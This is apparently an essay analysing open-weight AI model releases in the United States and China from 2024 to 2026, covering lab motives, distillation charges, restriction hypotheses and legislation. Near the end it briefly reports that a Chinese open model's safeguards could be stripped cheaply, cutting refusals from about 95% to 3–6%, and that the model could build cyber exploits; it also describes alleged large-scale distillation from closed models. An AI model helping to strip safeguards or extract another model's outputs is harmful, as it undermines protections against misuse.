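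| Model | Date | Threat of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | High: SB 1047 was before California's legislature |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Low: Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had revoked Biden's order |
| GPT-OSS | August 2025 | Low in Washington, but New York's RAISE Act awaited a signature |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Early 2026 | Low: New York had softened the RAISE Act |
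| Muse Spark (kept closed) | April 8, 2026 | Low |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | Higher in July, lower by August |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15, 2026 | Mixed: some proposals would protect open weights, others restrict them |

American labs kept releasing open models when the threat of restrictions was greatest. During that period, Databricks published DBRX, and Meta published Llama 3 and then Llama 3.1, the most capable American open model up to that point. Meta retreated after the threat had eased, launching Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026. On April 28, Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that White House support and the absence of calls in Congress for bans gave developers confidence to build open models.

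Nolan reports that in October 2025 Anjney Midha, another a16z partner, credited the AI Action Plan with freeing American researchers from worry about regulation. Midha predicted "a wave of open-weight models from American labs" within three to five months, or between late January and late March 2026. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, with about 120 billion parameters, in early 2026. But larger original models from American labs were rare before August, so if there was a wave, it consisted of small and medium-sized models. The larger American releases came in the autumn.

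The summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. In late July, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, discussed a "growing push to restrict open models", and several large companies signed a letter against premature restrictions that month. Meta released Muse Glimmer about two weeks later, but earlier in August the administration had told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to Reuters. Meta may have released the model despite the threat of restrictions or because that threat had just shrunk. Meta had probably settled on its plan before it heard about the exemption, because Zuckerberg had already published an opinion piece on the same themes in July.

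### What the timing can miss

Seven models are a small sample, and Meta made four of the decisions to release or withhold a model after Llama 3.1. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about Meta than about American labs in general.

Labs also plan far ahead. The period of greatest threat ended in September 2024, and if decisions take 18 months to show up in releases, its effects would have fallen between March 2025 and March 2026. Meta's retreat fits that window well, but OpenAI moved toward openness in the middle of it with GPT-OSS. A long delay is also more plausible for decisions about training than for decisions about publishing. A company has to choose a model's data and size early, but it can decide whether to release the weights after the model is finished, as Meta was still doing with Muse Spark 1.3.

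Llama 3.1 fell below SB 1047's computing threshold, but the bill would have covered a successor trained with a little under three times as much computing power. A developer worried about the bill might therefore have released Llama 3.1 without much concern and still hesitated over the next generation. The bill had already failed, though, by the time Meta was deciding what to do with Behemoth.

The threat of a ban can even speed up releases, since a company that expects one next year has a reason to publish this year. Some companies might have released open models in 2024 for this reason, although none said so.

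The comparison also cannot show whether pressures that stayed roughly constant from 2024 to 2026, such as copyright and liability law, discouraged openness. Zuckerberg's complaint about training data concerns such a pressure, so the timing of releases is not evidence for or against it.

The largest gap in the evidence is about small companies. Meta and OpenAI can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while a start-up may avoid a legal risk that a large firm would accept. If a founder chose a closed product in 2023, or an investor declined to fund an open one, there is no release to count. Evidence of such decisions would have to come from the companies' records or from the people involved. a16z invests in AI start-ups and is well placed to collect it, but Ramaswamy and Perault offer no examples.

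## Why Chinese labs released open weights

Most Chinese labs had far fewer foreign customers in early 2025 than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they had less revenue to lose by publishing their weights. They were also short of chips, and many foreign companies did not want to send their data to China. Publishing weights eased these problems, and the Chinese government approved of it.

It is harder to say how much each motive mattered, because a lab's public statements about openness are partly advertising and its internal discussions are private. The most useful evidence comes from companies that changed their policy on open weights, and from comparing companies with different businesses.

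### Users abroad without a sales business

A company needs servers, support staff, contracts and considerable trust to sell a closed model in another country. A company with an open model can leave most of this to its users. Airbnb, for instance, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Hosting the model in the United States greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China. A Chinese lab selling access to a closed model on its own servers could hardly offer the same assurance.

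Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both use Chinese models, but neither has ever paid a Chinese model developer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a Stanford study of China's open-weight labs, found that the labs hoped to steer users of free models toward paid products, but that nobody yet knew how well this would work. In August 2026, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) still said that the Chinese AI industry's profits were weak because open release relies on future revenue.

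Text models earn little inside China, and foreign demand now drives the growth in Chinese labs' income, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps labs improve their models, which then attract more users. The loop must be weaker for a customer like Airbnb, since a lab learns little from a model that runs on someone else's servers.

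Open release also improves a lab's reputation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that open source was more a cultural practice than a commercial one. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing and earned respect for it, and that keeping a model closed would give it only a temporary advantage. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise found that researchers saw open release as a way to gain credibility. Webster adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that other start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received how open release could help them attract investors and staff.

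Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that Chinese labs give away something that cost them little. It cites DeepSeek's statement that R1 cost $294,000 to train. That figure covers only the further training that turned an existing model, V3, into R1. DeepSeek put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Even the combined sum is small by American standards. A low cost makes it easier to give a model away, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek did so, since the company could have kept the model closed and sold access to it.

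An American restriction on open models would have helped Chinese labs win users abroad, because anyone who wanted to run a model on their own servers would have had fewer American ones to choose from. It could have made winning those users harder only if it had also covered non-American weights, for example by forcing Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to remove them.

### Competition after R1

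On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek published it under the MIT License, which lets people use, change and redistribute it with almost no conditions. A week later, Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users liked R1 and V3 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better.

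Baidu's response is the best evidence that competition led a company to change its policy. Its chief executive had been one of the most prominent defenders of closed models in China, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Alibaba, which had restricted the use of some Qwen 2.5 models in 2024, released Qwen3 under much more permissive license terms in April 2025. By January 2026, openness had become the norm among Chinese companies, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

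Chinese labs were already releasing open weights before R1, however. DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024 and Alibaba published Qwen2 that June, and V3 gave China the lead in quality before R1 appeared. Competition therefore better explains why so many companies joined in during 2025 than why the leaders began. These companies were competing largely with one another for developers, investors and engineers, so restricting American open models would have removed Llama as a competitor but left the rest of the competition in place.

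### Alibaba's many sizes and its cloud

Alibaba first released Qwen3 as a family of eight language models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters and covering 119 languages. The smallest can run on a phone, while the largest needs a powerful server. A developer can try an idea on a small model for free and move to a larger one when the product grows. Many will then want to rent computing power.

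Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so it can profit from a free model if users rent the computing power to run it from Alibaba. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba markets Qwen to businesses as an "AI operating system" and names HP and AstraZeneca as clients. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which might bring Alibaba more cloud customers in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have no large cloud business, so they work through other providers or install models on clients' own machines. At least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025.

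It is unclear how many Qwen users become Alibaba cloud customers. Airbnb used Qwen without becoming one. In 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own interface, which suggests that a cloud business can also be a reason to keep a model closed. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba has more infrastructure than the start-ups to serve users itself and has other services to sell them. Alibaba resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

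Most downloads of Chinese models are of Alibaba's Qwen, so the company's interest in promoting its cloud business matters a great deal to China's lead in downloads. A rule restricting American open weights would not have affected that business, except perhaps by sending it some of Llama's users.

### Too few chips to serve the world

A lab needs chips both to train new models and to serve customers. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese labs can buy, so serving more customers can slow a lab's research. If the lab publishes its weights, users and cloud companies can run the model on their own chips. Webster lists this among the reasons open release appealed to Chinese start-ups. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

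Chinese labs designed their models around scarce computing power. Many of the models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters work on each token. R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek later developed a version of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted it, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Efficiency alone does not explain why the labs released open weights, because it also makes a closed service cheaper to run.

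Alibaba, which had the most infrastructure of the leading open developers, withheld its best model in 2026, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs. This pattern fits the idea that chip shortages pushed labs toward openness, but Alibaba's cloud business would also explain it.

If the explanation is right, the chip controls encouraged Chinese labs to publish weights while also making training harder. Toner and colleagues had cited chips only as a reason to expect China to stay behind. Restricting American weights would not have changed the chip shortage or the incentive to publish that it created.

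### State support and the House investigation

The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since at least 2017, when it published a national AI development plan. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that it had mostly educated engineers, funded research and supported computing infrastructure, and had seldom subsidized open-weight developers directly. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that direct state support went mainly to chips and to the software frameworks used to build models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had little or no direct state help. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang, to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention.

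Two US House committees give the Chinese state a much larger role. On November 20, 2026, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook* after a seven-month investigation. They had written to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in April and added DoorDash in July. The three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings and met privately with federal agencies, AI developers and researchers. One aim, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), was to find out whether American businesses had to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

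House committees found that companies adopted Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. The highest American open model was tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In Mozilla's separate September 2026 comparison, an open model came within two points of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index at 30% of the list price. The committees also describe a shortage of American alternatives, which arose while American companies were free to publish any model they liked.

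The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and three are too few to show how common Chinese models are in American business. The cases also show that the use of these models can be hard to trace. Anysphere had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports that comparison. The company had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

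The committees describe open release as a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees add that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help the leading labs bear heavy losses. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Record that Beijing was using state policy and capital to kill competition (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

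This is good evidence that Beijing wants foreign countries to use Chinese models and helps pay for it, but weaker evidence that the government caused the releases that gave China the lead. DeepSeek published V3 before Beijing took much notice of it. Asia Society now describes the company as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that depends on expected state backing. State money may therefore better explain how the labs keep releasing open weights than why they started.

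An American restriction would probably have strengthened Beijing's motives. Chinese diplomats already contrast their country's openness with American export controls and closed models, and a ban on American open weights would have made that contrast easier to draw.

### The distillation charge

The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. They cite a September 8 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and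 say DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1.

China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. It also cited an earlier ministry statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If true, this would show a double standard without clearing the Chinese companies.

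DeepSeek had already given a more specific answer in 2025, when the journal Nature reviewed its R1 paper. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train V3 could have contained text written by AI. Its denial contradicts the agencies' account, in which DeepSeek deliberately targeted the reasoning abilities of American models to train R1.

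Independent evidence is limited. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of Chinese and American policy, points out that American companies' own figures show very modest access to their models, particularly by DeepSeek. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, compared with 13 million to MiniMax.

The amounts are small compared with what a lab needs to train a model from scratch. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. Distilled data could not have replaced V3's basic training, but even a small amount could have noticeably improved a finished model's reasoning, coding or use of tools. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to teach reasoning to its six small models. The public evidence does not settle whether distillation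 was the core of any lab's strategy.

### What the leading models took from American ones

If Chinese labs had still depended on American open weights in 2025, their best models should have been derivatives of Llama. According to the developers' technical reports, they were not. Each lab trained its own weights from scratch:

| Model | Released | Tokens in basic training | Earlier work it drew on |
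|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | The architecture of DeepSeek V2 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | About 36 trillion | Training data generated with Qwen 2.5 models |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | An architecture similar to DeepSeek V3's |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 23 trillion | Distillation from Z.ai's own specialized models |

DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model rather than on American weights. By 2025 Chinese labs were borrowing designs from one another, as 01.AI had borrowed the design of Meta's Llama in 2023.

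American open weights were still of some use to Chinese labs. DeepSeek had built two of its six small models on Llama and the other four on Qwen, so without Llama it would have lost two secondary products. Meinhardt and colleagues note that after ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese labs started by building on Llama or its architecture. Their engineers may have learned things from this work that they later used in their own models. A restriction in 2023 might have slowed that learning, but one in 2025 would have come too late.

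Chinese labs relied more heavily on other American resources. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Chinese labs buy roughly $500 million worth of training data each year from data-labeling companies in the United States, according to a Forbes report that the House committees cite without confirming. If the agencies are right, the labs also relied on the outputs of closed American models. One speaker at a House hearing on DeepSeek called the company's reported distillation a "silver lining", saying it showed that China still depended on American innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

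A ban on publishing weights would not have cut off any of these, although the strictest ban NTIA described would have made distillation harder because it also covered API access. The evidence from 2025 is therefore strong against the claim that Chinese labs depended on American open weights, but much weaker against the broader claim that they depended on American AI.

### Whether Chinese openness will last

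Most of these motives could weaken as the labs succeed. A lab that is already famous gains less from publicity, and one that earns money abroad has more to lose when other companies run its models for paying customers.

Chinese labs have begun adding commercial terms to their open-weight licenses. In July 2025 Moonshot published Kimi K2 under a modified MIT License that required any company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. Webster writes that Moonshot later sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that sell access to its models, and that Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Most users can still download and run these models for free, but the models are less open than R1 was.

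Beijing might also restrict open releases. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese technology. The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026).

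There were other signs of caution. In May, authorities began requiring some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress in July.

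The same month, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against taking this as a promise, because Xi also called for security and controllability. He thinks officials will restrict open releases only if they see security risks that outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits and can't be reduced by other means. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to restrictions, because the state already monitors the internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen, is more likely to change officials' minds. They may also feel they have time, because the leading Chinese models trail the American ones and dangerous abilities will probably appear in the United States first.

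They may have less time than that suggests. Webster wrote in August, when an American and British government analysis still rated Chinese models well below the best American ones at offensive cyber tasks. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees cite an estimate that anyone could remove most of the model's safeguards for $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Z.ai had already published the weights, so if Beijing had a limit in mind, it was above this model's abilities.

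DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its weights, according to Asia Society. If Beijing ordered Chinese labs to stop, Airbnb and other foreign users could keep running the models they already downloaded, but they would have to look elsewhere for better ones.

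## What an outcome without restriction can show about restriction

Opponents of restriction predicted that China would take the open-weight lead if the United States restricted its own models. The United States did not restrict them, and China took the lead anyway. This result cannot refute the prediction, which was only about what would happen under restriction.

The United States did not restrict open-weight models, and China led in 2025 anyway. The prediction that China would lead if the United States restricted them may still be correct, but there is now less reason to believe that restriction would have made the difference. Opponents of restriction needed that second claim, because a bad result under restriction is a reason to avoid it only if the result would probably be better without it. Similarly, suppose a doctor warns a patient that he will have a heart attack if he stops taking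 a drug, and the patient has one while still taking it. The warning may have been correct, since he might have had one without the drug too, but he now has less reason to believe that the drug was protecting him.

### Three hypotheses about restriction

If the United States had restricted open weights in 2024, the restriction might have decided who led, made no difference, or speeded up a Chinese lead that was coming anyway:

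| Hypothesis | With restriction | Without restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | China leads | The United States leads |
| No difference | China leads | China leads, just as soon and by just as much |
| Speed-up | China leads sooner or by more | China leads |

Nobody can observe the same country both with and without a law, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The events of 2025 show only what happened without restriction. They count against the decisive hypothesis, but they fit the no-difference and speed-up hypotheses equally well, because those two disagree only about what would have happened with restriction.

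### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome should change someone's beliefs. The person considers only two hypotheses, "decisive" and "no difference", and initially gives each a probability of 50%.

People who thought restriction would be decisive expected American labs to stay ahead if the government left them alone, though not with certainty. So let China's lead without restriction have a probability of 20% under the decisive hypothesis. Under the no-difference hypothesis, let it have a probability of 75%. That is less than 100% because Chinese labs might have stumbled or stopped publishing. Now multiply each starting probability by the probability of what happened:

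- Decisive: 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.100
- No difference: 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375

The products add up to 0.475. Dividing 0.375 by 0.475 gives 0.79, so the probability of the no-difference hypothesis rises from 50% to about 79%, and that of the decisive one falls to about 21%.

If the speed-up hypothesis is added and takes half of the 50% assigned to the no-difference hypothesis, each has a probability of 25%. The probability that China leads without restriction is also 75% under the speed-up hypothesis, because restriction can't speed anything up if it doesn't happen.

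| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of China's lead without restriction | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 50% | 20% | 0.1000 | 21% |
| No difference | 25% | 75% | 0.1875 | 39.5% |
| Speed-up | 25% | 75% | 0.1875 | 39.5% |

The ratio between no difference and speed-up stayed at one to one after China took the lead. Someone who had started with 40% for no difference and 10% for speed-up would have ended with 63% and 16%, still a ratio of four to one.

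Restriction would have helped China under both the decisive and the speed-up hypotheses, so their combined probability matters for policy. It falls only from 75% to about 61%. Even if the outcome had ruled out the decisive hypothesis completely, the probability that restriction would have helped China would still be 50%.

### What the example depends on

The result depends on how firmly someone expected American labs to keep the lead. If the chance of a Chinese lead without restriction had been 40% under the decisive hypothesis, the probability of the no-difference hypothesis would have risen only to 65% in the version with two hypotheses. If that chance had been 60%, the probability would have hardly changed, reaching 56%. Zuckerberg wrote only that confining American work to closed models would raise the chance of not leading, so China's lead counts less against him than against anyone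 who treated restriction as the main danger. The chance of a Chinese lead under the decisive hypothesis should also be higher if, as a16z argues, mere proposals for restriction had already deterred American releases.

Developers download and adapt models largely because they are good, so China's leads in quality, downloads and derivatives are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Repeating the calculation for each lead would therefore be a mistake, and would raise the probability of the no-difference hypothesis from 50% to 98%.

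The outcome also fits a view that none of the three hypotheses covers, that restriction would have kept China from leading. Michael McCaul, the congressman behind the ENFORCE Act, said the bill was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. His remark followed a Reuters report that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model. If China depended on American weights, one would expect it to lead after the United States kept publishing them. Someone who shared McCaul's view could therefore argue that the United States lost the lead by failing to restrict them.

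Answering that argument requires looking at how Chinese labs built their models, not just at the outcome. The leading Chinese labs trained their main 2025 models from scratch and used American weights only for secondary ones, so restriction would probably not have stopped China from taking the lead.

### How much restriction might have changed

To choose between no difference and speed-up, one has to estimate what users of American open models would have done if those models had been unavailable. Lambert and Brand's download totals allow a rough calculation for a complete ban. At the start of March 2025, Chinese models had 97 million downloads and American ones 177 million. Over the next year, the Chinese total grew by an average of 23% a month.

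If all downloads of American models had stopped that March and nobody had switched to a Chinese model, China would have reached 177 million in about 2.9 months, at the end of May instead of in late July. If every lost American download had gone to a Chinese model, China would have caught up in late April. Both scenarios exaggerate the effect of a ban, because people could have kept using the Llama models that Meta had already published. A ban starting in March 2025 would therefore have brought forward China's lead in downloads by three months at most, if Chinese downloads grew at that average rate. An earlier ban would have had more time to work, and one in the spring of 2024 would have blocked Llama 3.1, probably bringing forward China's lead in quality as well.

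The effect on the size of the lead could have been greater. Chinese models accounted for 62% of new downloads in the year to March 2026, American ones for 32% and everyone else's for about 6%. The Chinese share would have been 91% if nothing had replaced the American downloads, and 94% if Chinese models had replaced them all. Both figures are probably too high, since people could have kept using older Llama models. But the no-difference hypothesis is still hard to believe of a complete ban, because removing a competitor with a third of the downloads almost automatically increases the leader's share.

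California's SB 1047 was a narrow bill that would have covered only models trained with much more computing power than Llama 3.1. If Governor Newsom had signed it, American open releases might have looked much the same through 2025, which would make the no-difference hypothesis quite plausible. Much of the disagreement about what "restriction" would have done comes from people having different restrictions in mind.

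Meta's retreat is the closest thing to an experiment, because it removed much of the American competition without a law. By August 2025, Llama had dropped out of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, and Chinese models had taken a majority of the tokens. Many customers evidently moved from an American open model to a Chinese one, as the speed-up hypothesis predicts they would after a ban. But DeepSeek had released R1 that January, and some of those customers would have left Llama for it even if Llama 4 had been better.

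### The letter of July 2026

Opponents of restriction now argue that it would remove the remaining American competition. This can be true even if China would have taken the lead with or without restriction, so the events of 2025 do little to weaken the argument.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the latest debate over restricting open models. Within a day of its release on July 16, 2026, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for web interface coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of distillation. Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* describes proposals in the White House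 and Congress to ban or severely limit such models.

In response, Nvidia organized an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. It has 25 signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's later copy (2026) lists more than 250, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open weights lower costs, save customers from depending on a single supplier, and give cyber defenders models comparable to those attackers use. They ask officials not to restrict open models too early, because they think doing so would weaken competition or "drive innovation overseas".

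The letter never mentions China, and the closest it comes to the handoff claim is the word "overseas." It also doesn't specify which restrictions the signatories have in mind. These could be a limit on publishing American weights or a ban on American companies using Chinese ones, which was the more immediate prospect that July. A company could have signed because it feared losing Llama's successors or Qwen. DoorDash, a heavy user of Chinese models, is on the longer list of signatories.

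Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia has an obvious interest in open weights because it sells chips to people who run models of any kind. The rule works less well for Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models but signed a few days late. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks they reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. Their signatures are weak evidence that they intend to publish more of their own models.

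Other writers made the point about China directly. An August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued that open AI would survive licensing, publication limits and liability standards, but that these rules would "ensure the world's open AI ecosystem is Chinese". According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), rules that penalize open models at home would mean "ceding global leadership in open models to other countries". Hedlin warned against any decision to "cede the global open-weight market to China".

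Phrases about ceding the lead fit 2024 better than 2026, because by 2026 the United States had already lost it. The United States could still give up its position as the main challenger, which improved in the autumn of 2026 when Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines released stronger open models. A complete ban on American open weights would therefore have removed more competition in December than in June.

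Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, opposes overbroad restrictions but accepts targeted controls on the most capable models. He argues that overbroad controls push developers around the world toward Chinese models and hardware.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress was meanwhile considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), which would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models. The department would identify barriers, work with American companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help American models compete. It would also have to assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including risks to personal data, censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. It would then publish comparisons of their adoption, cost and performance with those of American models. Only models that American persons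 develop and make available can count as "qualified", according to the bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans.

The bill would not limit the release of any model. A House subcommittee approved it on September 1, 2026, and it then went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Global Times, accused the bill's supporters of a double standard for promoting American open models while publicizing only the risks of foreign ones.

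The shortage of good American open models was a larger problem than slow adoption. Developers quickly took up OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, but American labs released few models of that quality, and the Act gives them no strong reason to release more. Removing barriers to adoption would help most if good American models existed and too few people used them. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee put building an American alternative first among its recommendations.

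Hedlin's proposals aim to increase the supply of American open models. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. The labs would be paid only on delivery, but he thinks the promise would help them raise private money beforehand. He also suggests that closed labs sell American open labs the right to train on their models' outputs. If the main obstacle to American open releases is commercial, as Meta's history suggests, measures like these should do more to encourage releases than a promise not to restrict them.

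### Whether restriction now costs less

China's lead can also support the opposite conclusion. If the United States has already lost the open-weight lead, restriction can no longer cause that loss, so restricting models to protect against misuse now has fewer drawbacks.

People worry about this position more than they openly defend it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked in August 2026 who was leading the campaign for restriction and answered that nobody admitted to it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he observed that because China makes the best open models, the idea of open weights can seem "foreign and almost unpatriotic". That might make restriction easier to pass, but it would not change its economic cost.

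Alexander is neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would wait for a first serious misuse to persuade the public, partly because safety advocates would waste their influence by pushing for a ban now. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which he thinks would give some warning. A ban after an attack could stop the next American release, but it could not recall the model the attackers had used. If that model was Chinese, a rule on American weights would never have covered it.

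Supporters who have put their names to proposals for conditional limits justify them by danger rather than by lower costs. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to review open and closed models alike and to ban those that fail. He calls a ban on open models as such "a terrible idea". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed such a ban in a July 2026 statement on behalf of the company, but called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. Masnick replied that Anthropic would in effect ban everything that makes open models good. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, takes a similar approach to MacCarthy's and proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and on the context in which people will use a model.

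Such a rule could still become law. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would amount to restriction if it covered models whose developers wanted to publish the weights. The White House had left open models out of its voluntary review, but sources told The Daily Signal that it could add them later (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

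The downside of restricting American open models has probably shrunk less than the argument about a lost lead suggests. American models still received about a third of new language-model downloads in the year to March 2026. Giving up on them would also make it harder to regain the lead, which may be worth more than it once seemed. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Global Times, citing Xinhua, reported that open models accounted for 54% of the tokens on Vercel's AI service on August 25, up from nearly a third in June. The daily share varies, and it had been 62% three days earlier.

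Restricting American open models would cost American businesses far more if they also lost access to Chinese ones. A study cited by the American Action Forum, another think tank, found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. A company that lost access to American open models could avoid most of that difference by switching to Qwen or DeepSeek. If Washington also banned Chinese models, many companies would have to pay for closed ones.

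### Whether it would also achieve less

The obvious reply is that restriction would now also protect less, because anyone can download a Chinese model instead. *Openness Made All of This Possible*, a statement from the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, says that restrictions on Chinese models "do not make those models disappear". The point is even stronger against a rule that covers only American models, since the Chinese ones would remain legal.

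NTIA's idea of marginal risk, the danger a release would add to what is already available, helps to test this reply. If a Chinese open model can already give the same help with a cyberattack, blocking the American one prevents very little. Meta claimed first place for Muse Spark Open only among American open models, which suggests that an attacker could find a Chinese model at least as good for most tasks.

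A country whose models trail in general ability can still produce one that is more dangerous in a particular field. In Meta's weapons tests, its closed model Muse Spark did better than an open model on the chemical steps, though it did worse on the biological ones. Publishing Muse Spark might therefore have given some attackers something new.

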